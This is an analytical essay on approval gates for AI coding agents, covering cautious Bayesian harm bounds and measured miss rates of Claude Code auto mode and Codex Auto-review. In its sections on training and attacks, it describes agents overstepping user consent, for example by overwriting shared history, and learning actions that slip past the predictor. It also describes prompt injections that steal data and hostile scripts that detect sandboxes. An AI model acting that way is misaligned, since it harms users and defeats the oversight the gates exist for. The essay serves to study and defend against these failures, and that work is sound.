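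In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocks change an agent's behaviour. But if the agent's choices vary from run to run anyway, some of these attacks would also have succeeded in a repeat run without a gate.

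Developers can address this problem by testing the gate live, in an environment where mistakes do no damage. Ray proposes that anyone who reports on a gate should state whether the agent can see that the gate blocked it, and should run the same tasks with and without the gate. Such tests measure one agent paired with one gate, so developers need to repeat them for a new version of either.

### Forecasts that influence the verdict

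When a gate shows its forecast to a reviewer, the forecast can affect the verdict it predicts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still be calibrated however strongly its forecasts influence outcomes. But Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be perfectly calibrated yet explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Suppose tired reviewers see a forecast of a 1% chance of rejection for every action, and reject 1% of actions at random. The forecast is calibrated, but neither it nor the verdicts distinguish bad actions from acceptable ones. If the reviewers would have followed a more informative forecast, the uninformative one helped cause the random verdicts that make it look correct. Perdomo's theorem also assumes that forecasts affect outcomes but not which cases come next, so it doesn't cover an agent that changes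 its proposals after one is blocked.

Defining the forecast's target more precisely removes part of the difficulty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of Covid-19 forecasts. If a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing that prevents them, no single forecast can be right, but separate forecasts for what happens with and without distancing can be. For a gate, the corresponding target is the verdict a careful reviewer would give without seeing the forecast. A developer can collect such verdicts by hiding the forecast from reviewers in a random sample of cases.

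### Training the agent and the predictor

Training can give an agent a lasting tendency to choose actions that the predictor wrongly approves. If a developer trains an agent behind a gate and rewards it for completed tasks, only the actions that pass can earn a reward. Any type of bad action that earns reward and gets past the predictor will become more common, even if the agent never deliberately searches for it. Error rates measured before this training therefore don't apply to the trained agent.

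A predictor built from a language model also inherits whatever earlier training did to that model's probabilities. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding a model for agreeing with people makes its confidence less reliable. Sahoo trained one version of Qwen3-8B to agree with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident language, and a control version on correct answers to trivia questions. Both versions and the original model then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

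| Version | Expected calibration error | Error after rescaling (800 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| Trained to agree | 0.103 | 0.042 |

Despite the paper's title, the experiment found no collapse. Training the model to agree raised its calibration error by 0.006 compared with the original, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and neither was the difference from the control (p = 0.41). After Sahoo rescaled the probabilities with 200 labelled questions, the agreeable model's error was 0.005 higher than the control's but lower than the original's. Sahoo argues that the gap from the control is a lasting effect of the training, but a gap that small could easily be noise.

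The result does not show that such training is harmless. The confidence intervals were wide enough to include an error several times larger than the one observed, and Sahoo cites earlier work that found worse calibration in models trained on human feedback. The original model also resisted the pressure, correcting the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts before training. Most importantly for a gate, Sahoo measured confidence on ordinary exam questions, which contained no wrong suggestion to agree with. An approval predictor may have to judge an action while reading the agent's argument for it, which is when a habit of agreeing would do the most damage. The practical precaution is to recalibrate after every round of training, on examples that include such arguments.

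### Accurate on past cases or on new ones

Even without any of these pressures, the agent's work can change. Suppose a company gives its agent a new tool, and 200 of the 9,000 actions that CLEARING rates at 0.1% now involve it. If 10% of those 200 are bad, the gate lets through 20 bad actions with the new tool and about 9 others. Overall, 0.32% of the allowed actions are bad, which is within a tolerance of 0.5%. Checking only the overall rate would therefore miss the problem, as it did with the database changes.

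Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how well a predictor would work in new cases. They discussed this under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an AI alignment wiki page about systems that carry out limited orders from people. Christiano thought such a system would lose little by acting on predicted orders instead of real ones.

Christiano expected the predictor to make errors, but not errors that look malignant. A predictor doesn't need a full understanding of human values to predict that users won't give orders that foreseeably lead to their own deaths. He also thought that a classifier trained to flag instructions with a 1% chance of a vigorous objection could catch most of the instructions that people would vigorously object to. Such a classifier is close to a gate with a tolerance of 1%. But he wrote that "something may go wrong" if something optimizes the plans to get past the classifier.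 An agent that looks for the most rewarding action a gate will allow comes close to doing that.

Yudkowsky replied that "good enough" could mean either reasonable given the data so far or accurate in the case at hand. In his ten-barrel example, guessing red for the tenth meets the first standard but not the second. The barrels stand for aspects of human values that past judgments do not determine. Yudkowsky also expected that most AI systems worth building would not reliably predict people at the most critical moments.

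Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how hard it is to predict humans. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano treated everything called "predicting humans" as about equally difficult. Yudkowsky thought a cautious system that makes a burrito and reports any large side effects could be much easier to build than one that predicts what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano doubted that a system could avoid harm without predicting what its user would regard as harmful.

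Calibration tests, proper scores and conformal guarantees all use past cases, so they can establish only that a predictor meets Yudkowsky's first standard. That may be enough for routine actions that resemble the labelled ones, where Christiano's optimism is reasonable, but it is not enough for a rare action whose acceptability depends on something the earlier cases never tested. Hostile input can make test results less reliable still, because it can shift a judge's scores away from those it gave in ordinary tests.

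A gate has an advantage over the system that Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed, because it can stop an unfamiliar action or ask about it instead of guessing. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies when an agent can be sure of avoiding irreparable harm by asking a supervisor for help. It points out that most learning algorithms essentially try every behaviour to see what works, which is safe only if no single mistake is too harmful.

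Asking helps only if the gate can detect when it should ask. Arbital's page sets the same condition for consulting the user, that the system must first identify an ambiguous situation as ambiguous. Nine harmless red barrels give no warning that the tenth might be dangerous, but a system can record that it has not inspected the inside of a barrel. Similarly, a gate can detect that the predictor has not been given the contents of a script the agent wants to run. It can then ask, or act on a cautious upper estimate of the risk, even when every similar script so far has been harmless.

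## Gating on a cautious bound instead of the best estimate

In Yudkowsky's ten-barrel example, the contents of the first nine barrels fit two hypotheses equally well, that all ten barrels hold red balls or that only those nine do. A predictor that reports a single probability in effect averages over such hypotheses, so a hypothesis with little weight hardly affects the result. A cautious gate instead acts on the highest probability of rejection under any hypothesis that is still plausible.

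The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed such a rule for harm in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. The AI tracks every hypothesis that is plausible given its data, and refuses an action if any of them predicts that the action would cause major harm. If the true hypothesis is among them, it does not predict major harm from any action the rule allows.

### Three hypotheses about one action

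Suppose an agent wants to run a setup script from a new supplier, and three hypotheses about the overseer remain. The *posterior weight* of a hypothesis is its probability given the data. It combines a *prior weight*, assigned before seeing any data, with how well the hypothesis predicted the data.

| Hypothesis about such scripts | Posterior weight | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer accepts nearly all of them | 0.70 | 0.01% |
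| The overseer objects to a few | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| The overseer objects to a common feature of them | 0.05 | 10% |

The average is 0.70 × 0.01% + 0.25 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.56%. The third hypothesis supplies nine-tenths of it.

To find the cautious value, a developer must decide which hypotheses count as plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, rank them by posterior weight and keep a hypothesis if

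its weight ≥ *α* × (its weight + the weights of all hypotheses ranked above it),

where *α* is the plausibility cut-off. The third hypothesis stays in while *α* is at most 0.05, and the second while *α* is at most 0.25/0.95, or 0.263. The first always stays.

| Estimate used by the gate | Value | Tolerance 0.5% | Tolerance 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.56% | stops | allows |
| Cautious, *α* up to 0.05 | 10% | stops | stops |
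| Cautious, *α* from 0.05 to 0.263 | 0.2% | allows | allows |
| Cautious, *α* above 0.263 | 0.01% | allows | allows |

With *α* at 0.1, the "cautious" value is lower than the average because the rule discards the third hypothesis, which has 5% of the weight in the average. The cautious value can also change abruptly. If the overseer approves one more such script, the third hypothesis's weight falls to 4.5%. With *α* at 0.05, the cautious value then drops from 10% to 0.2%, while the average only falls to 0.51%.

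If the weights are right, the average is calibrated and is the value to use under the cost-loss rule. A developer might still prefer the cautious value because the weights may be wrong and because errors tend to occur together. Over 100 such scripts, the average implies about 0.5 expected rejections, but this combines a 95% chance of almost none with a 5% chance of about ten.

### Bounding the probability of harm

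Bengio and colleagues assume a list of hypotheses, each of which gives probabilities for the observations and for a yes-or-no event called harm. One hypothesis on the list is true and has a positive prior weight, but nobody knows which one. The gate rejects an action if an upper bound on its probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

The first result covers independent observations from an unchanging source. The gate multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by the probability of harm it gives, and uses the hypothesis with the largest product. In the example, which has rejection in place of harm, the gate uses the third hypothesis, because 0.05 × 10% exceeds the other two products. With enough data, the true hypothesis permanently has the largest weight. Another hypothesis can then have a larger product only if it gives a higher probability of harm, so the probability the gate uses is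 at least the true one. The theorem gives no figure for how much data is enough. Before that point, the gate would choose a hypothesis with weight 0.95 and a 1% probability of harm over one with weight 0.05 and a 10% probability, even if the second were true.

An agent's choices affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. The second result allows for this and requires only that the true hypothesis stay on the shortlist of plausible ones. Let *w* be the true hypothesis's posterior weight. Bayes' rule multiplies *w* by the latest observation's probability under the true hypothesis, divided by its average probability under all the hypotheses. It therefore multiplies 1/*w* by the inverse of that ratio. When we average over observations that follow the true hypothesis, the true probabilities cancel, so 1/*w* does not rise on average.

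Bengio and colleagues compare 1/*w* to the price of a share that never rises on average. If the price had more than a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, an investor could profit by waiting for that. In general, the chance that 1/*w* ever reaches 1/*δ* times its starting value is at most *δ*. So if

*α* < *δ* × the prior weight of the true hypothesis,

then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true hypothesis never leaves the shortlist. The highest probability of harm on the shortlist is then at least the true one, for every action and at every step.

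This condition limits the choice of *α*. If the three hypotheses began with equal prior weights, a 95% guarantee requires an *α* below 0.017, which gives a cautious value of 10%. An *α* of 0.1 gives a value of 0.2%, but the theorem then provides only about 70% confidence. A simpler version of the bound, which needs no shortlist, divides the largest product by *δ* times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. This bound is 30% here, but it can exceed 100% if the true hypothesis has a small prior weight.

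### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game small enough for exact calculation. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features. An option's average payoff is the number of its features that also appear on a hidden list. There are 1,024 possible lists, and each is a hypothesis. A payoff above a set level causes an explosion that ends the episode, so the most profitable options are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 choices, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each gate.

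A gate that knew the hidden list prevented nearly all explosions at strict thresholds. At a threshold of 10% it often failed, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The cautious gate rarely stopped anything when *α* was near 1, and explosions were frequent. It stopped almost everything when *α* was near 0. At values in between, it performed much like a gate that used the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

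The game favoured the average because the researchers drew the hidden list from the agent's prior distribution, which made the average exactly calibrated. The experiment therefore could not show whether caution helps when the weights are wrong.

It did show that the bound can fail for dangerous actions, where it matters most. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an *α* below 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee when *α* is above about 0.001. With a large *α*, the bound still held more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. It was usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion.

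### From harm to disapproval

The theorems bound the probability of harm, not of disapproval. The proofs require only a yes-or-no event, so a developer can substitute the overseer's rejection for harm without changing the mathematics. Verdicts are also easier to collect than observations of harm, because an overseer can reject a proposal before it does any damage. But the hypotheses must then describe the overseer's judgment, including what the overseer knows about the world, and the bound no longer covers harmful actions that the overseer would approve.

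The labels also have to come from careful review. Bengio and colleagues discuss two hypotheses, one that predicts whether harm occurs and one that predicts whether someone records it. While the recording works, the data cannot distinguish them, so with a small enough *α* both stay on the shortlist and the gate uses the more cautious one. An approval gate has the same ambiguity, since its labels could reflect careful verdicts or quick clicks. But tired reviewers often approve dangerous commands, and each such approval lowers the weight of the careful-verdict hypothesis until the gate drops it and predicts clicks.

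Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied the same shortlist to models of a person whose choices the system imitates. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to the person choosing it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives 70% to archiving a file and 30% to deleting it, and another gives 40% and 60%. The system then archives with probability 40%, deletes with probability 30%, and asks the person the other 30% of the time.

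As the plausible models come to agree, the questions become rare. In a toy example with about half a million models of a travel agent who recommends restaurants, the system asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, though most steps required no recommendation. No simulated client quit over bad recommendations in any of 20 runs. The models included the true one, as the theory requires.

### If the truth is not on the list

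In the setup-script example, suppose *α* is 1% and the overseer approves 16 more such scripts in a row. The third hypothesis drops off the shortlist, and the cautious value falls from 10% to 0.2%. Without a list of hypotheses, a developer would need about 1,500 approvals in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rejection rate is below 0.2%. Sixteen are enough only because the list contains no rate between 0.2% and 10%.

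If the true rate is 2%, there is a 72% chance of 16 approvals in a row, and the cautious value is then ten times too low. More data will not fix this. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the weight settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth in *relative entropy*, a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts the data, which here means the 0.2% hypothesis. A gate with a tolerance of 0.5% would keep allowing scripts of which 2% are bad. In other cases, the weights may never settle. If a coin is fair but the only two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%, the weight swings back and forth forever, and at times only the 40% hypothesis is plausible, which puts the chance of heads too low.

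The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* mainly criticises the bound for guaranteeing nothing if the true hypothesis is missing from the list. It argues that checking for that hypothesis means verifying that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The post also objects that the proofs require the list to be countable, meaning that its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

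The countability objection is the weaker one. Cohen and colleagues point out that all computer programs that describe a person's behaviour form a countable list. But a list that long makes the prior weight of each entry tiny. If the prior halves with each bit of program length, a true hypothesis of 100 bits has a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and a 95% guarantee needs an *α* one-twentieth of that. The shortlist would then include very far-fetched hypotheses, and for almost any action, some of them would predict disapproval. A longer list is more likely to contain the true hypothesis, but it also makes the gate block more actions.

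Bengio accepts that missing hypotheses are the serious danger, while spurious ones only make the AI too careful. As a partial remedy, he proposes that the AI consider every hypothesis in the human literature, so that it misses only what people also miss. This would help an approval gate more than a gate against harm, because an overseer's objections mostly rest on ideas that people already have.

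### Computing the bound

Four of the six open problems that Bengio and colleagues list concern computation:

- how to estimate the posterior weights efficiently
- how to find the most cautious plausible hypothesis while the agent waits
- how to work with partial hypotheses, since a complete one would be too large
- how to correct for errors in the learned estimates, including loopholes that the agent has learned to find.

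A fifth is how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability.

They suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights and to propose cautious hypotheses. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can approach the exact posterior with more computing power alone, so safety could improve as AI gets more powerful. However, more computing power cannot add a hypothesis that is missing from the list. Even a hypothesis on the list can be hard to recover, because a network that wrongly gives it a negligible weight will almost never propose it, so the mistake will go undetected.

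A developer could instead train several approval predictors and use the highest forecast. This takes few resources, but predictors trained on the same data can make the same error, and the theorem does not apply to them.

### Caution that blocks useful work

The remaining open problem is overcaution. Suppose a hypothesis matches every past verdict but predicts a rejection for the next kind of action. Collecting more verdicts on the old kinds won't reduce its weight relative to competing hypotheses. Only an answer about the new kind can show whether the prediction is right, so a cautious gate needs a person it can ask about new kinds of action.

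Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, analyse an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose hypotheses allow for a large negative reward. After a run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or lower, and also at random times, to learn what the mentors know. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at nearly all steps. They also prove that, if the possible negative reward is large enough, the agent never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has.

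The mentors' share of the work shrinks to zero, but slowly. In the proof's schedule, the chance of a random handover at step *t* is *t*^(−1/3), and each handover lasts ln *t*/(6(1 − *γ*)) steps, where *γ* sets how far ahead the agent looks. If *γ* is 0.99, which gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps, mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time after a million steps. The proof also assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list.

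A newer guardrail, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), goes back to using the average. It compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an output with the probability if it withholds the output. It blocks the output if release would raise the odds of harm by too large a factor, with a margin for estimation error. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% therefore counts about as much as one from 10% to 18%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases can add up to a large risk, and they leave open whether the data are sufficient to recognize a given hazard.

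In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, presents the design as a guardrail for other AI systems. LawZero says the safety case does not cover one-off honest mistakes. A gate that protects the only copy of a database has to prevent those too.

### What each guarantee says about one new action

A finite-sample guarantee that limits the miss rate to 1% covers bad actions like the labelled ones as a group, so it doesn't give a probability for any particular setup script. The guarantee can fail if the agent picks scripts that the predictor misjudges.

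The cautious bound does apply to the particular script. With a suitable *α*, we can be 95% confident that the script's chance of rejection is at most 10% and that all the other bounds hold too. An agent cannot break an exactly computed bound by choosing among actions, because the bound fails only if the true hypothesis leaves the shortlist. However, the 95% confidence level does not apply if that hypothesis was never on the list.

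A developer can combine the two by using the cautious value as the predictor's score and choosing the tolerance from labelled examples. The finite-sample guarantee then holds for actions like the labelled ones, even if every hypothesis is wrong. It does not cover unfamiliar actions, but a single plausible hypothesis that predicts rejection can still stop them.

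## Approval gates in use and their measured error rates

Auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's coding agent Codex are two widely used approval gates. In each, a language model compares a proposed action with a written policy and decides whether to allow it. Neither relies on a finite-sample guarantee or a cautious bound. The evidence for how well they work is error rates from separate tests. Auto mode's measured miss rates range from 6% to 81%.

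### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three tiers. The first allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, as well as actions covered by narrow rules the user has set. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as one allowing every Python command, because they would let the agent run arbitrary code unchecked. The second tier allows edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo through version control. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the third tier, a classifier.

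The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool outputs, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Restoring both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

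Under this design, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

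In August 2026 auto mode became the default on most Claude Code plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283. Fixed rules still apply to some actions. For example, Claude Code does not let the classifier approve deleting folders it recognizes as critical.

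### Fewer false blocks, more misses

Anthropic tested the first stage alone and then both stages together.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can correct false blocks and add misses, but it can't block an action the first stage allowed. It released about 95% of the acceptable actions it reviewed and about 11% of the overeager ones.

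Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the base rate, the share of actions that are bad. Suppose again that a stop causes a loss of *C* and a bad action causes a loss of 200*C*. The second stage then avoids a loss of *C* on 8.1% of acceptable actions and adds a loss of 199*C* on 10.4% of bad ones. The two-stage gate therefore has a lower total loss than the first stage alone only if fewer than about 0.4% of actions are bad. A false block in auto mode often leads to only one retry, so the real ratio of losses may be higher than 200, which would lower that threshold. Anthropic does not publish the base rate.

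The two error rates also differ greatly in precision. The false-block rate of 0.4% means about 40 blocks in 10,000 calls, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 0.5%. The miss rate of 17% means nine misses in 52 actions, with an interval from about 9% to 30%. Narrowing that to three percentage points on either side would take about 600 bad actions. (The first stage's 6.6% is not a whole number of actions out of 52, so it is probably an average over several runs.)

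These intervals account for chance but not for how Anthropic chose the cases. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes bad actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to choose the classifier's input, so the measured miss rate is probably somewhat too low for new cases.

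The two error rates also come from different sets of actions. Overeager actions that someone remembered to report may look very different from routine work, so a gate can tell those two groups apart and still fail to tell an authorized deletion from an unauthorized one. Testing whether it can make that finer distinction requires acceptable and bad actions that resemble each other.

### Consent that does not cover the action

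In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier detects the overwriting but treats the user's words as permission for it. In other cases, it treats approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried made the classifier worse overall.

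The main difficulty is predicting whether the user, after careful review, would say that the request covered the action. A predictor of physical damage would not address this, because the same command can be acceptable in one session and bad in another.

Auto mode's classifier is much more likely to allow an action that the user explicitly requests. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of how much privilege different defences leave open to an agent, tested auto mode by putting instructions for particular tool calls in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it. *Ajar* reports that auto mode allowed every call when the same instructions appeared in the user's input instead. A test's miss rate therefore depends heavily on whether the dangerous instruction seems to come from the user. Anthropic largely intended the classifier to defer to users, because they may have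 good reasons for risky commands, but designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to outside services, even when the user asks for them.

### Auto-review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's gate, Auto-review, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which Codex can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. A separate Codex agent reviews only the actions that need access beyond the sandbox, such as a network request or an edit elsewhere on the computer, and approves or denies each one.

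*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

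The reviewer gets more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer typically reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. The extra context can show where a job number came from, but it also gives a misleading agent or a planted instruction more ways to influence the verdict.

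Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of escalated actions that users had approved and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The first figure measures agreement with users rather than accuracy, and a gate that approved everything would score 100% on it. Some of the 0.9% that Auto-review denied may have been dangerous requests that users had approved too quickly.

Together the two figures suggest an upper limit on the share of actions that are bad, but only if the gate catches real bad actions at the same rate as synthetic ones. If it stops 90.3% of bad actions and 0.9% of all actions, at most about 1% of actions can be bad. If it caught only 30% of real bad actions, the limit would be 3%. The approval rate isn't enough to determine which catch rate is closer to the truth.

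The other catch rates depend on what the test counts. On synthetic prompt injections, in which hostile text tries to redirect the agent, Auto-review caught 99.3% of attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the catch rate fell to 90.2%, and the miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not very serious, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the approvals.

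On another test, MonitoringBench, Auto-review caught 96.1% of cases, where a case counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in the sequence. A reviewer with an independent 50% chance of catching each bad action would catch 97% of sequences that contained five. Trębacz and colleagues do not give sample sizes for the safety tests, so an outsider cannot calculate how uncertain these rates are.

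Auto-review has acknowledged limits. People and AI systems that deliberately attacked it found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also does not protect against an agent that hides its intentions, which can make a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

The April results also describe an older reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic's August announcement says that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post about configuring Codex, reports that OpenAI deprecated GPT-5.4 for many Codex users at the end of August. OpenAI's documentation still refers readers to the April post for evaluation results.

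### How 17% and 81% can both be right

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., April 2026) reported the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for work on servers and software deployments. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which items the agent may touch, how far the effects may reach or how much risk is acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the study compared auto mode's decision on each with a reference answer. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the bad actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

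The classifier never checked 93 of the 253 actions because they were edits inside the project folder, which the second tier allows automatically. This gap was worst in tasks to clean up leftover files. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents instead edited the files that recorded the system's state, and auto mode missed 92.9% of the bad actions.

The classifier missed 70.3% of the bad actions among the 160 actions that reached it. The published rates imply that about 64% of all bad actions reached the classifier and the other 36% were file edits, which did not. The classifier's own mistakes therefore account for about 45 percentage points of the 81% overall miss rate. If auto mode had also sent it the file edits, and it had missed the same share of them, the overall miss rate would still have been about 70%.

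The classifier stopped 31.9% of the acceptable actions it judged (its false-block rate) and only 29.7% of the bad ones. A gate that stopped three actions in ten at random would have done about as well, so the classifier's yes-or-no decisions had almost no resolution on these cases.

Both error rates were much higher on AmPermBench than in Anthropic's results, so a stricter or looser setting could not explain the gap. AmPermBench's cases are harder to tell apart, and they focus on the weakness Anthropic had reported in interpreting incomplete consent.

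The reported miss rates can be consistent if the samples differ in how many bad actions have ambiguous authorization. If auto mode missed 5% of bad actions that the user clearly did not authorize and 70% of those where authorization is ambiguous, it would miss about 17% in a sample where 18% of the bad actions are ambiguous, and 70% in a sample where all of them are. Bad file edits that bypass the classifier would raise the rate further. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% figure to the workload, and they do not dispute that figure.

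A new user cannot assume either rate, because the same gate can have different error rates for different users, even in one office. The rate may be closer to the lower figure for someone who gives precise instructions and works mostly through shell commands, and closer to the higher one for someone who tells an agent to "tidy up the deployment".

### Commands that look the same

Some bad actions have the same text as acceptable ones. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a command meant to clear old build files and recompile a program. In one project, the clearing step deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, the same command, run for the same user request, deletes the source code and its history.

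The study, from October 2026, built 102 dangerous tasks around such differences and gave each a *safe twin*, which has the same request and command but uses a harmless tool. A predictor that reads only the request and the command can't tell a task from its twin, so it has to give both the same forecast. If half of such cases are bad, the calibrated forecast is 50% for each, and better training can't separate them.

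Its remedy, Caper, runs the command in a sandbox without network access before deciding. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, then gives a short report to a language model. If the model approves, Caper keeps the results. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

*Shall We Approve?* replaced auto mode's classifier with this procedure inside Claude Code. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and false blocks on the safe twins fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. Both setups used the same agent and reviewing model, so the difference comes from the procedure. Because the reviewing model was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the 62.7% measures auto mode's rules and instructions with a substitute classifier, not the system that Anthropic's customers use.

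A further test shows why adding text to the prompt was not enough. It used the researchers' own reviewer outside Claude Code.

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

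Showing the reviewer more of the conversation and the predicted effects made it block more of both the harmful and the harmless tasks. It could tell them apart only with the observed effects. The third reviewer had the best result in the harm column, but it blocked most of the harmless work.

Running commands first also has limits. A rollback cannot undo a message that has left the computer, so Caper needs a closed network. A hostile script can also detect the sandbox and delay its attack. Willison describes an attack that poses a similar problem for auto mode. A package's instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch this, because the command looks like ordinary setup.

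### Blocks without a judgment

A broken reviewer, such as one that blocks every action, can have a low miss rate. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 50 scenarios in which the operation stays fixed and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, an employee may issue a refund while they have the authority to do so, but not after the employer withdraws that authority. Each scenario has two permitted and two forbidden versions, so a gate that always blocks gets half of them wrong. Three security experts labelled every version.

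In one run, a 9-billion-parameter model had to list the policy's requirements and its evidence before deciding. None of the 80 forbidden operations in the test set went through, but the model correctly denied only 22 of them. The system blocked the other 58 because the model's answers did not follow the required format and left it without a usable decision. The same fault blocked permitted operations, so only 10 of 80 went ahead. Forcing the output into a fixed format raised that number to 71 and still let through no forbidden operations. In later runs with some randomness in the answers, the model with the fixed format let through up to six forbidden operations.

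On a separate set of 1,215 requests from public access-control examples, a 27-billion-parameter model made one wrong approval. Adding a second model that could veto its approvals removed that error, but the second model also rejected 171 permitted requests.

Jing and colleagues compared eight guardrail configurations, which did not include auto mode or Auto-review. Two of the eight judged all 160 test versions correctly, so current models can follow written permissions when the evidence is clear. This suggests that the failures on AmPermBench came more from gaps in what users had said than from a general inability to read permissions.

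### Attacks designed to get through

Anthropic also paid for outside tests of auto mode, in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic studied some of the successful attacks and strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

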